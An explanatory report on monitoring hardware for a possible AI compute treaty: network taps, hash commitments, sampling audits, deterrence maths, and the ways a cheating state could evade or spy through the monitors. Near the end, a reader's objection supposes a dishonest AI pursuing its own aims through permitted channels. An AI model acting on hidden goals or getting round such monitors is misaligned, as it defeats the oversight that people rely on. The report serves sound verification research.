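# What a treaty on AI compute would require of its monitoring hardware

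## What a treaty would ask of monitoring hardware

A treaty on AI compute would limit what states do with accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that train and run large AI models. No such treaty exists, but researchers have begun to design the equipment it would need. Each state would want evidence that the other was complying, and would not accept that evidence from the other's own computers. One family of designs puts monitoring devices on the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world. The devices produce a sealed record of the traffic, and the two sides can later check samples of it without exposing the secrets it contains. Most of these designs date from 2025 and 2026. Many of their parts are on the market, but no complete system has been built.

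### Why a limit needs proof

The case for limits starts from dangers that cross borders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, name two: AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of very capable systems. They argue that threats on that scale have pushed rivals to cooperate before, as happened after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is under restraint too. US Vice President JD Vance raised this concern in 2025. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he asked whether China would pause as well, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster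 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that the United States might manage without a treaty, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. The report is about what to do if that approach fails.

Chips are a natural target for regulation because so few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. But Cankaya and colleagues point out that computing power has far more harmless uses than fissile material has. The same accelerator can answer homework questions or train a forbidden model, so a verifier learns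 little about compliance from counting chips and has to find out what they were used for.

What monitoring hardware must detect depends on the treaty's rules. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of such rules. Developers would report every model during and after training. Only models on an approved list could run, even inside the company that made them, and certain uses would be banned, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved users with weapons. A cap on total training computation would be easier to write down, but Cankaya expects such totals to reveal too little about compliance with rules like these. He therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, meaning every run of data through a model. This standard is very demanding,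 and he asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

### Inside the building

In an AI data centre, several accelerators share a server, a cabinet called a rack holds a stack of servers, and a fast network joins many racks into a pod, which can hold thousands of accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues want their design to work for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more.

A data centre carries two kinds of traffic. East-west traffic passes between the machines inside. Its volume is enormous, it tolerates little delay, and much of it consists of tensors, the arrays of numbers a model computes with, which mean little on their own. North-south traffic passes between the building and the outside world, and includes prompts, answers, file transfers and remote logins by staff. All north-south traffic crosses a router at the edge of the site and comparatively few fibres, each typically carrying 100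 gigabits per second. Just inside the router, a gateway usually decrypts incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues would place their monitoring device directly behind that gateway, where the traffic is readable and has not yet been distributed to thousands of machines.

### One request, from capture to audit

In the literature, the prover is the party whose data centre is being checked, and the verifier is the party that demands evidence. In the worst case, the prover is a government acting together with its companies. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for those of other states.

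The monitoring designs use four components. A network tap copies the traffic on a link and sends out only hashes of it. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the data has changed, but the fingerprint alone does not reveal the data. An active warden sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites its free fields and timing so that they cannot carry hidden messages. The auditing environment is an isolated set of computers inside the prover's site that checks selected records and releases only an agreed verdict.

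Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request arrives over a monitored fibre, the accelerators compute a reply, and the reply leaves over the same fibre in small packets, mixed with other users' traffic. The warden cleans the packets' headers and evens out their timing. The tap hashes the contents in groups, regardless of where each request begins or ends, and sends the hashes down a separate fibre. A glass splitter divides that fibre's signal so that both parties receive the same hashes. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that nothing else went out, and stores the traffic with a manifest that matches hashes to requests. Later, perhaps after months, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers this request. The prover must bring the matching data into the auditing environment, along with the details needed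 to rerun the computation, such as software versions and random seeds. Each side's own computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation to see whether it gives the recorded reply (the replay), and screens the result against the treaty's rules. If the two computers agree, a short verdict leaves the site. If the prover cannot produce data that fits the hash, it fails the challenge outright.

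This sequence combines Cankaya's account with the device that Cankaya and colleagues specify, and nobody has run it end to end. Cankaya and colleagues report a software simulation and precedents for the individual components, but they acknowledge that the setup still needs empirical validation.

### Two demands that pull apart

The monitoring hardware must prevent the prover from hiding significant work and the verifier from learning secrets. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A full copy of the traffic would satisfy the verifier, and a log written by the prover would reveal nothing the prover wanted to keep secret. Meeting both with the same hardware is difficult because almost any detail that helps the verifier can also be used to steal secrets.

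The verifier needs to know when each record was created, or the prover could invent records afterwards. But a tap that timestamped its own hashes could hide stolen data in the last digits of the time, which nobody can check. Cankaya therefore proposes that the tap send no timestamps and that each party record when each hash arrives. Much of the engineering works in the same way, by restricting what a device can do and letting both parties monitor what it can still do.

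The prover has to assume that a tap built by the verifier might be used to spy on it, while the verifier has to assume that a tap built by the prover might forge its output. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Each side relies on its own electronics, and they share only parts such as glass splitters, which are simple enough for both to inspect.

Cankaya and colleagues concede that blocking all hidden communication is probably futile. They aim instead to make any significant violation likely to be detected, which should be enough against a covert adversary, one who cheats only if it expects not to be caught. But they leave open whether a cheater would need one secret training run or several, and at what scale, so it is unclear how large a violation must be to count as significant. Until someone settles this, engineers can measure how much a device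 leaks but cannot tell negotiators whether the leak is acceptable.

He also sets practical targets, based on his sense of what governments and companies would accept. The equipment should be able to be added to existing data centres, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### Taps among the other methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Two concern computing that a state has declared. Subgoal 1A is to check that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and 1B is to check that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other two concern undeclared computing. Subgoal 2A is to account for all use of known data centres, and 2B is to make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

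To reach these subgoals they propose six layers of verification, drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The accelerator logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what the chip does | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
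| Network taps | Mutually vetted devices intercept data between chips and look for mismatches with declared use | Can fit existing chips | Technical, logistical and security problems; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors help estimate total computing, for comparison with declared work | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
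| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected route | Simple, with precedents, ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals sources | Has precedents; a state may be able to act alone | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

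Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But they expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that depend on people could give some assurance fairly soon.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose addresses subgoals 1A and 2A. It also supplies raw evidence for 1B, though somebody still has to decide which models and uses to forbid. It is weaker than the tap layer in the table because it taps only the links to the outside, whereas Baker and colleagues have in mind taps on the data that chips exchange with one another. An outside tap makes the results of a forbidden computation hard to carry away, but it does not stop the computation. This is a serious obstacle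 if the result is a large model, but a much smaller one if the result is a yes or a no. For such small results, Cankaya and colleagues look to further checks, including taps on the internal network.

Taps must also intercept all, or almost all, communication, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). A concealed radio transmitter would bypass even a flawless tap, so the monitoring system needs guards and sensors around the building as well as electronics.

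### The data centre nobody declared

Taps cannot find undeclared data centres, because a tap only records traffic on a fibre that inspectors already know about. Finding such data centres is subgoal 2B, which Cankaya and colleagues do not attempt.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search covered only large facilities, so a determined effort could find more. Tracing ownership worked better and linked 15.7 million chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

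Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings, partly because many modest sites can now train a model together. These positions are largely compatible, because if states could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. With either approach, the usefulness of a tap's records depends on how complete the chip inventory is.

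### Diplomacy in December 2026

No agreement between states requires taps, wardens or anything like them. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. They did not discuss chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week both governments had announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage limits computing or provides for inspection.

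Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed regulation, arguing that it might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The rule would also be hard to check with a network tap, because a record of traffic can show what a model computed but can hardly show who made the decision.

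On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for verification in general and left the choice of method open.

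Research on verification between the United States and China is at a similarly early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, compares approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will need further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

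## The nation-state adversary and the standard of proof

How strong the monitoring hardware must be depends on who will attack it. RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1, an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000, up to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions from a 2024 RAND report. An OC5 operation is roughly what 1,000 people could do over several years with up to $1 billion, skills years ahead of published research, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The most capable states reach this level only in the handful of operations that matter most to them. OC4 operations, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million, are much more common, and the leading states can run more than 100 of them annually.

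A state that wanted to defeat an AI treaty would probably make doing so a top priority, so designers plan for OC5, RAND's category for top-priority state operations. Even that may be too low, since Scher and Thiergart allow for states that spend billions of dollars to evade verification, which is more than RAND's definition provides for.

### When the attacker owns the building

Advice on resisting OC5 attackers usually assumes that the defender controls the site. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies cut their most sensitive network off from the outside world, install radio shielding and double-doored entrances that stop anyone from following an employee in, and have at least two vetted people present in sensitive areas. The company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building.

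Under a treaty, the verifier's taps would be in a building that the prover owns, powers and staffs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal secrets from an AI developer, including direct physical access to the machines, bribery and compromised suppliers. An outside attacker has to work for each of these, but a prover that wants to tamper with a tap already has physical access and can order its staff to help rather than bribe them. The verifier regains some control only through the guards, sensors and inspections that the treaty allows.

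Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies must plan secure buildings and hardware years ahead, but Cankaya wants monitoring equipment that states can install in weeks or months. His plan therefore works only if a lower standard of security is good enough. He argues that it is, because a cheating state would want to stay hidden.

### A cheating prover and a spying verifier

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government colluding with its own companies. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because everything except the purpose may look legitimate. He argues that if auditors can detect this by rerunning computations, they can also detect unapproved models and secret training.

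A cheating prover gains little by switching off the taps, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To avoid detection, the prover would have to make the verifier's own devices send false records that could pass audits done months later, perhaps with better software than existed when the records were forged.

A spying verifier wants the prover's code, training data and model weights (the numbers learned in training). Cankaya sees three ways for the verifier to get these secrets out. It could hide them in the signal that carries the hashes, send them through the walls by a physical side channel such as radio, or recruit the inspectors and guards. The prover can check its own copy of the hash signal and insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

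The verifier needs only good odds of detecting significant cheating. The prover wants its site to be no less secure with the monitoring equipment than without it, and a high probability of noticing a theft afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it.

### Cheaters who must stay hidden

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who distrust one another but want to compute something jointly from their private data. Researchers had mostly assumed either that such parties would follow the rules but try to learn each other's data, or that they would do anything to cheat. Protocols built on the first assumption protected too little, and few built on the second were efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary, who is willing to break the rules but does not want to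 be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

Their guarantee depends on a number ε, the deterrence factor, which is above 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties detect cheating with probability at least ε × q. Some cheating may still succeed, but protection takes much less computation. In one of their protocols, a party sends several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. With a matching safeguard on the inputs, ε is 1/2 for three copies and about 9/10 for ten.

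Cankaya turns this into a condition for deterring a state:

probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

If the verifier would detect a violation half the time, the penalty for exposure has to be more than twice what the violation is worth, assuming the cheater keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure wiped out the gain, the penalty would only have to exceed the gain. Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction between versions of their model, and observe that bank robbers are harder to deter if they can keep the money when caught. A state that secretly trains a model would likewise keep it after exposure, unless its rivals could force it to give the model up.

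In ordinary computer security the attacker has the advantage, because it can try as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues that a treaty reverses this, because a state that has to stay hidden fails as soon as one attempt is detected, and each further attempt adds to its risk. If each attempt carried an independent 5% risk of detection, a state that tried 50 times would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection. The verifier can also combine unrelated methods. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to be largely independent, so an employee might still expose a prover that gets past the taps.

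Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on monitors attached to the accelerators themselves, argue that verification only has a purpose if states hide their violations, since nobody needs monitors to discover an open one. They expect states to be much better at concealment than companies. A company has to keep its circle of accomplices small for fear of whistleblowers (though dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the emissions fraud), while a state might use hundreds of specialists.

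The deterrence condition also shows that a verifier can make up for weak detection by making exposure more damaging. In the basic covert model, a victim who detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the victim can publish without revealing its private data, and that a dishonest accuser cannot forge. The paper argues that cheaters fear public humiliation and legal consequences so much that even a small detection probability ε would deter them. That seems plausible for companies but is less clear for a state that expects a decisive military advantage, and no cryptographic protocol can determine how other states would respond.

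### How many checks are enough

Rerunning every computation would need about as much hardware as the data centre itself, so auditors would check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the records involve violations. One random check misses them with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of finding at least one violation is

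P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the violation rate p is 1% and auditors make n = 300 checks, the probability that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so they find a violation about 95% of the time. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks, so a violation rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Cankaya calculates the following values.

| Checks | Chance of detecting a 1% violation rate | Chance of detecting a 0.1% rate | Rate that a clean result rules out at 95% confidence |
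|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

If a state cheats on 0.1% of its records, an audit of 300 checks has about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, so to deter the state, the loss from exposure would have to be nearly four times the gain from cheating. Ten such audits of different records raise the chance of detection to 95%, if the state keeps cheating at the same rate. Auditors can run these audits long after the event, but Cankaya adds that the consequences must come soon enough to deter anyone.

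The formula does not include the size of the data centre, because each check has the same chance of hitting a violation whether the site produces a million records a day or a trillion, provided the fraction of violations is the same. Large sites therefore need only a tiny fraction of their records checked. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers about 17 billion requests a day, and auditors who use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing its private data. Researchers have measured one such proof, for a model with 13 billion parameters, at 803 seconds on a single accelerator. At that rate, 100 accelerators, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. That covers only one request in 1.6 million, but a day without a failed proof would rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. For a model 100 times larger, he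 expects each proof to need ten times as much accelerator time. Only the time per proof is a measurement, and the rest is his extrapolation.

But 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly five million. The number of checks stays constant only if the treaty tolerates a fixed fraction of violations, which lets a larger data centre hide more of them. If the treaty instead had to catch a state that made 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the auditors would need about 51 million checks for 95% confidence, and that number would grow in proportion to traffic. With 11,000 checks, they would have less than one chance in a thousand of catching the state.

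### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. Hash commitments help by fixing the records before the verifier picks any. The checks must also be independent, but the verifier may have to challenge whole stretches of traffic because the tap ignores where files begin and end. If violations cluster, auditors may learn little more from 300 records in three stretches than from three separate checks. Smaller records let auditors make more checks with the same computing power.

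The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks caught only half of violations, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding a 1% violation rate, and auditors would need 600 to get back to 95%. Auditors can therefore make up for imperfect detection by running more checks. False alarms are a more serious problem, because they follow the same formula. If a check wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, then 3,000 checks of a completely honest data centre have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm. That is the same chance that 3,000 perfect checks have of exposing a state that cheats at a rate of 0.1%. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at that error rate every million would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

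### Leaks to the prover and leaks to the verifier

Random checks work well for the verifier, who can tolerate a little cheating, but they help the prover much less because a stolen secret can't be recovered. Cankaya therefore sets very different limits on leaks in the two directions.

In a leak to the prover, the prover's operators exchange data with their own accelerators without the taps recording it. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, and that a low enough limit can make secret use of the accelerators impractical. Reaching zero would be far harder. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The same channel could still carry almost 11 megabytes a day, or close to two million words of plain English, which is more than enough for the few pages of text that a forbidden use of an approved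 model might produce. Cankaya leaves the question of how much a cheater could achieve at a given rate to red teams, groups that attack a system to test it.

Even a few bits leaked to the verifier matter. The auditing environment contains programmable machines that the verifier controls, and they work directly on model weights, training data and customers' data. The verifier could program such a machine to select which bits to send, or even to leak by failing on purpose. When the two sides' computers disagree, no verdict leaves the site, and the verifier can learn one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

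This near-zero limit is more realistic than it sounds because the auditing environment may fill only three racks, which guards can protect far more closely than a whole data centre. But either each monitored site would need its own environment, which would give a verifier more chances to spy, or sites would have to send confidential data off-site to a shared one. Cankaya has not settled which arrangement governments would accept.

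### What to watch, what to inspect and what to distrust

Cankaya sorts the equipment and its surroundings into three classes by how much assurance inspection can give. He presents these classes as assumptions based on his research and conversations with security experts, and he invites corrections.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | Everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the prover's servers; the cabling of taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
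| Inspected at random | Glass splitters and other analog parts that the design relies on; the sensors that listen for radio and sound; who made each device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Information-processing chips, unless the party relying on them made and assembled them at home; software, unless that party wrote it at home or can verify it mathematically |

The last class is so strict because there is no accepted way to prove that a chip contains no hidden flaw. Whether the hardware is trusted also depends on which country is judging it. The United States could trust a tap that contains American chips, while China could remain permanently suspicious of it.

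The classes depend on one another. A verifier trusts a tap because it built the tap, but it has to know that the device in the rack is still the same one. Random inspections check this, and between inspections only the guards and cameras protect against a swap. Sampling is much weaker for devices than for traffic. If a site has 50 taps and the prover has replaced one, an inspection of five finds it only 10% of the time. Inspectors would have to examine nearly all of them to be confident, which is possible with 50 devices.

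### Rehearsal, rare violations and open defiance

The argument that a covert attacker is at a disadvantage depends on the verifier having a chance to see the attacker's failures. A state could build a replica of the monitoring system and fail there in private, repeatedly, before attacking the real one. Cankaya concedes this but replies that an attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, each time, using a flaw that open testing had missed. The attacker also cannot learn from a replica which records the verifier will choose. But the attacker can use it to find a flaw that defeats the tap every time. Checking more samples does not help against such a flaw, because the hashes are false before the verifier picks any. In that case, independent layers matter more than the number of checks.

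An adversary can also achieve some goals with very few violations. Petrie and Aarne point out that evading limits on accelerator use might require tampering with thousands or millions of devices, while stealing secrets might require tampering with only one. Sampling therefore works best against a long campaign that leaves many records, such as a large secret training run, and worst against a single valuable act.

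A state may also stop caring about secrecy, either because the gain from a violation has grown until no penalty outweighs it or because the state has decided to leave the treaty and use its accelerators freely. Petrie and Aarne expect such a state to put thousands of experts to work on defeating the monitors. Evidence of tampering would no longer deter it, so Petrie and Aarne would want hardware that permanently disables the accelerator when someone interferes. A network tap cannot disable an accelerator and can only show that a state has stopped complying, perhaps early enough for others to respond.

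Petrie and Aarne accept imperfect security as long as the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations riskier through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. This history suggests that a state may accept the risk of exposure for many years if it thinks the weapons are worth having and the chance of detection is low.

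### Doubts from readers of the draft

When Cankaya published his paper as a draft and asked for criticism, several readers in the online discussion questioned the assumption that an alarm means cheating. In his design, the hardest judgements, such as whether a conversation served a forbidden purpose, would fall to inspector agents, AI programs that screen the records. One reader expected these agents to flag so many innocent records that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the alarms. Another argued that a cheater could keep its violations about as common as the false alarms and wait for the verifier to get used to the alarms, without having to avoid the samples at all.

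This objection is stronger than the one about replicas, because it applies even if every device works as designed. Cankaya's paper admits that deterrence weakens when a state can blame a malfunction, and calls for tests to find the typical false alarms, followed by an agreed procedure for investigating the rest. The reader answered that the false-alarm rate is a property of the detector, so it limits what any procedure can establish. Nobody has measured that rate for inspector agents under attack by a state. Until someone does, the 95% in the sampling table fits simple checks, such as whether a record matches its hash, much better than judgements about purpose.

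The same reader doubted that auditors could replay computations exactly, since one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent a match. The reader also feared that the restrictions would drive serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that running a finished model normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that he had tested this on different hardware. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya would probably start with finished models and rely on audits of newly trained ones until methods for checking training are ready.

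Another reader worried that the prover would control too much, including the sampling and the way the tap groups traffic into hashes. The paper partly answers this, because the verifier picks the samples and both parties must agree on the grouping. The same reader also raised the case of an honest prover whose AI is dishonest, which a contest between two states leaves out. A model pursuing its own aims could act through permitted channels, and its traffic would match its hashes. The threat of exposure would deter it only if it cared what happened afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

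## Network taps and the record they commit

Every audit starts from a record that a network tap made. If the tap missed some traffic, or hashed it in a form that nobody can reproduce, later checks cannot fix the problem. Designers therefore want the tap to do very little and to do it the same way every time.

### From light to hash

Traffic in a fibre travels as pulses of light, so the tap first needs its own copy of that light. A passive tap uses an optical splitter, which diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to a second fibre while the rest continues to its destination. An active tap interrupts the fibre, converts the light into bits, processes them and sends fresh light out on the other side.

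The tap then has to find the content. Each packet carries a payload, such as part of a prompt or a reply, wrapped in headers that hold addresses, sequence numbers and error checks. Networking software fills some header fields with random values and normally discards them. If the tap hashed the headers too, an honest prover that had lost one of these values could not reproduce the hash, because changing a single bit of the input changes the whole hash. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya, describes two ways around this. The tap can hash only the payloads, or the prover can store the headers too, which would roughly triple the storage. Cankaya and colleagues hash only the payloads and leave the headers to the active warden.

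Finally, the tap hashes the payloads in groups of packets and sends off the hashes. To answer a later challenge, the prover must produce exactly the bytes that went into the hash.

The tap does not interpret those bytes. In his working paper, Cankaya proposes fixed circuits that read only the outer layers of each packet, because a device without software gives attackers very little to exploit. Such a tap ignores where files begin and end, so he asks readers whether it should recognise whole files instead. That would make challenges more precise but add circuitry that someone could attack.

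### What a treaty-grade tap must guarantee

Cankaya's research note sets conditions that ordinary network taps do not have to meet:

- Every route into and out of the monitored machines must pass through at least one tap. One forgotten maintenance port could defeat the system.
- The tap must record everything on its link once, without dropping, duplicating or inventing anything. If it only takes samples, the parties must agree on how.
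- The hashes must reach the verifier complete and in order. The tap signs them with a secret key, which needs protection from the factory onwards.
- The logic must be simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically, or at least to inspect.
- The tap must not noticeably slow the network or make it less reliable.

A signature shows that a hash came from the tap, but not that every hash arrived. Cankaya's working paper suggests that the tap could also sign a running summary of every hash so far. If the prover deleted a hash on its way out, the next summary would not match the hashes received.

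The length of the hash also matters. One 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million packets a second, according to *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab report from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design. At that rate, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash by accident after about nine seconds on average. With a 128-bit hash, it would take more than a thousand years.

Deliberate collisions are much easier to find. A prover could search for two messages with the same hash, one forbidden and one innocent, then send the first and show auditors the second. For an ordinary 128-bit hash, this takes roughly 2^64 attempts, or about a day for one chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner. With the 256-bit hashes that Cankaya and colleagues use, the search would take far too many attempts to be feasible.

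### How many packets to a hash

Both sides must agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash, where each packet carries one token, a word fragment that language models read and write. Suppose one reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash then covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the prover has to supply both conversations, and the auditors have to rerun both.

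Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more computation per challenge. The extremes are one hash per packet and one hash per month, and checking a monthly hash would mean repeating a month of work.

Very small groups also leak secrets. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a verifier can hash likely messages and look for matches, which cryptographers call a dictionary attack. Language models typically choose from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and use the results as a lookup table to read every reply.

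Each extra token multiplies the number of possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the verifier has a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5.2 × 10^20 a month. If each position in the message has V plausible tokens, the longest message the chip can cover in a month has n tokens, where

n = log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(V)

With V = 200,000, n is about 3.9, and a thousand such chips would raise it only to 4.5. But real text is more predictable than that. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next, n rises to about 7. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing more packets together (for example, 100).

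The second remedy looks much safer. A verifier with a good language model might narrow each token to 16 candidates on average, and the same chip could then try every combination for a sequence of about 17 tokens in a month. Ten tokens would therefore be too few to prevent guessing, but 100 would be far more than the chip could search. Unpredictable details in the messages, such as timestamps, also make guessing harder, although future message formats might leave them out. Larger groups give less protection to a file that the verifier already has. If no other traffic came between the file's packets, the verifier could hash the file from each possible starting point and learn whether it had crossed the link.

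### A year of traffic on disk

The prover must keep the payloads for as long as the verifier may challenge them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage this would take for a site with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the least efficient common format, which puts each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
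| 100,000 accelerators × 2,000 tokens a second | 200 million tokens a second |
| × 200 bytes per token | 40 GB a second |
| × 31.5 million seconds in a year | about 1,260 petabytes |
| ÷ 28 terabytes per hard disk | about 45,000 disks |
| × €500 per disk | about €22.5 million |

This is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, but it covers only one copy and excludes the servers and electricity that the disks need. If the tap hashed every packet separately, the hashes would add another 200 petabytes a year. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would cut that to 2 petabytes.

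The payloads could shrink too, because most of each 200-byte message is the same wrapper every time. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 fits in 18 bits, so a prover that stored only the tokens and could rebuild the wrappers exactly would need about 14 petabytes instead of 1,260.

The larger uncertainty is how much other traffic leaves the data centre. The calculation covers chatbot replies, and Cankaya says he had no data on the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre. He tested one other workload, which was image generation on H100 accelerators. A fast image model put out about 300 times as much data per hour as a language model, though much of that gap disappears once the wrappers around language tokens are counted and the images are compressed. File transfers and staff logins remain unmeasured.

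### Edge, storage and accelerator links

Taps can go in three main places, and Cankaya expects different methods to suit each. He estimates the cost of parts only, as a share of the data centre's cost.

| Place | What the traffic reveals | Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Prompts, replies, file transfers, remote logins | Active taps that hash everything | about 0.01% |
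| Storage network | Which models and datasets the machines load, and when they save a model in training | Passive taps that hash everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between accelerators | The tensors that machines exchange during a computation | Passive taps that record random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Active taps suit the edge because a short delay there does little harm when a language model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. An active tap can also clean the traffic as it passes, but if it breaks, the link goes down. Cankaya estimates that a 256-accelerator pod earns about $100,000 a day, so operators would want spare hardware in every tap.

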